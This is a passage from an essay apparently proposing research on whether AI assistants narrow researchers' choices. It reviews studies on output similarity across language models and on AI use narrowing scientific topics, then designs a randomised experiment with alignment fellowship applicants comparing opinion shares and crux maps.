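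These scores probably exaggerate the problem. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examined pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8, because answers to one request share a topic and a style. Jiang and colleagues had used responses to unrelated requests as their baseline, and now say that it was not a matched one. The original pairs still scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, so some excess similarity remains. Neither team measured how similar people's answers would be.

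Jiang and colleagues had described two groups of metaphors, in which time was a river or a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues examined the metaphors in a new sample of 750 responses from 15 models and found that 80.5% included a river and only 13.6% a weaver. A sculptor and a pickpocket were both more common than a weaver, and there were many rarer images, such as a glacier and a candle. The responses were still heavily concentrated on the river, but models already produce alternatives, and the team found that changing the prompt reliably made responses more varied. An assistant could similarly ask a model for cruxes that its usual answer leaves out.

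Dai and colleagues, unlike the researchers in the other two studies, asked models for cruxes. Some of the cruxes that different models wrote depended on the same event. If assistants also give similar cruxes on alignment questions, researchers might run their experiments on the same few issues.

Science may already be narrowing as researchers adopt AI. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), later accepted by *Nature*, examined 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. The researchers used a language model to identify the 310,957 papers that involved AI. They then placed every paper in a mathematical space where similar topics lie close together, drew random batches and measured how wide an area each batch covered.

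Batches of AI papers typically covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than batches of other papers, and the difference appeared in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that built on the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than papers that built on the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues describe "lonely crowds" of researchers who work around the same popular result without engaging with each other. This makes accidental duplication more likely.

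The narrowing seems to happen mainly because AI is most useful where data are plentiful. Scientists who used it published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. The rewards here seem to go to people who work in crowded areas, whereas Kitcher's prize-seekers spread out because crowding reduced their chance of a reward.

The study is weaker evidence about AI advice. Most of the papers used older machine learning to analyse data, though early results from the large language model era look similar. Hao and colleagues excluded computer science, which covers most alignment research, and could not fully establish that AI caused the narrowing. The 4.63% drop is also fairly small. An assistant that suggests what to study could have a larger effect than a data analysis tool, or a smaller one if researchers mostly ignore its suggestions.

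### An experiment on project choice

Researchers could compare the formats directly by giving them to people who are about to choose a project. Applicants to alignment fellowships would be suitable, because many have not yet committed to an approach. Before reading anything, each would say which project they had in mind and give probabilities for a list of cruxes. The organisers would then assign them at random to one of four groups:

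| Group | What its members read |
|---|---|
| Control | A description of the problem and existing methods, without shares or cruxes |
| Opinion shares | The share of researchers who favour each approach |
| Single map | The same crux map for everyone |
| Varied maps | One of ten crux maps with different cruxes |

All the texts should be about the same length. The group with varied maps would show whether any clustering comes from the format or from giving everyone the same cruxes.

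Each participant would then write a short proposal for a project they were willing to carry out. The organisers could fund some of the proposals so that the choice of project had real consequences. Picking these by lottery from those that met a basic standard would be better than holding a contest, which would encourage participants to guess what the judges liked.

To measure spread, coders who did not know which text a participant had read would sort the proposals by approach. Schaeffer and colleagues counted metaphors with a measure that would work here too, the effective number:

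*D* = exp(−Σ *s*ᵢ ln *s*ᵢ)

Here *s*ᵢ is the share of proposals that take approach *i*. *D* is 1 if everyone chooses the same approach and 5 if people divide evenly among five. A 60/40 split gives 1.96 and a 90/10 split gives 1.38. One dominant approach and many rare ones can have the same *D* as two equally common ones, so the organisers should also report the largest share. They should also report how many approaches attracted at least five people, in case an approach needs a team to make progress.

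Spread alone is a poor goal, since participants could achieve plenty of it by choosing at random. Specialists should therefore rate each proposal without knowing its author's group. Each proposal needs several ratings because alignment researchers often disagree about which proposals are good. The specialists could also estimate each approach's chance of success, given how many people chose it, and say which approaches would probably fail together. The organisers could use these estimates to calculate the chance that at least one project in a group succeeds, which rose from 60% to 68% in Kitcher's example. This chance is higher when the projects are better and when they are less likely to fail together.

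The experiment would need many participants. If 30% of people who read one format chose a particular popular approach, the organisers would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50% under another format. For a rise to 40%, they would need about 350 in each group, or 1,400 in all, which is probably more than alignment fellowships could supply in a year. If participants discussed their plans, their choices would not be independent, and the organisers would have to assign whole cohorts, rather than individuals, to each format.

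The organisers could ask participants for their probabilities again after the reading, and comparing these with the ones given at the start would help explain the result. If opinion shares narrow a field by changing beliefs, the probabilities in the group that read them should move closer together. If crux maps preserve diversity in the way the detector example suggests, people who disagreed about a crux before the reading should still disagree afterwards and choose different projects because of it.

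One round would miss the feedback that left no one working on approach B in the reported-majority example. The organisers could add later rounds in which new participants read shares that included earlier participants' choices. They would need to run several separate sequences, because the participants in any one sequence might settle on an approach by chance. Lorenz and colleagues mention an experiment of this kind on music, in which almost any song of average quality could become a hit once listeners saw how often others had downloaded it.

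After a year or two, the organisers could check who was still working on their chosen approach and what evidence there was for it by then. A format that kept people working on an approach after it had clearly failed would score well on the spread of approaches but waste their time.
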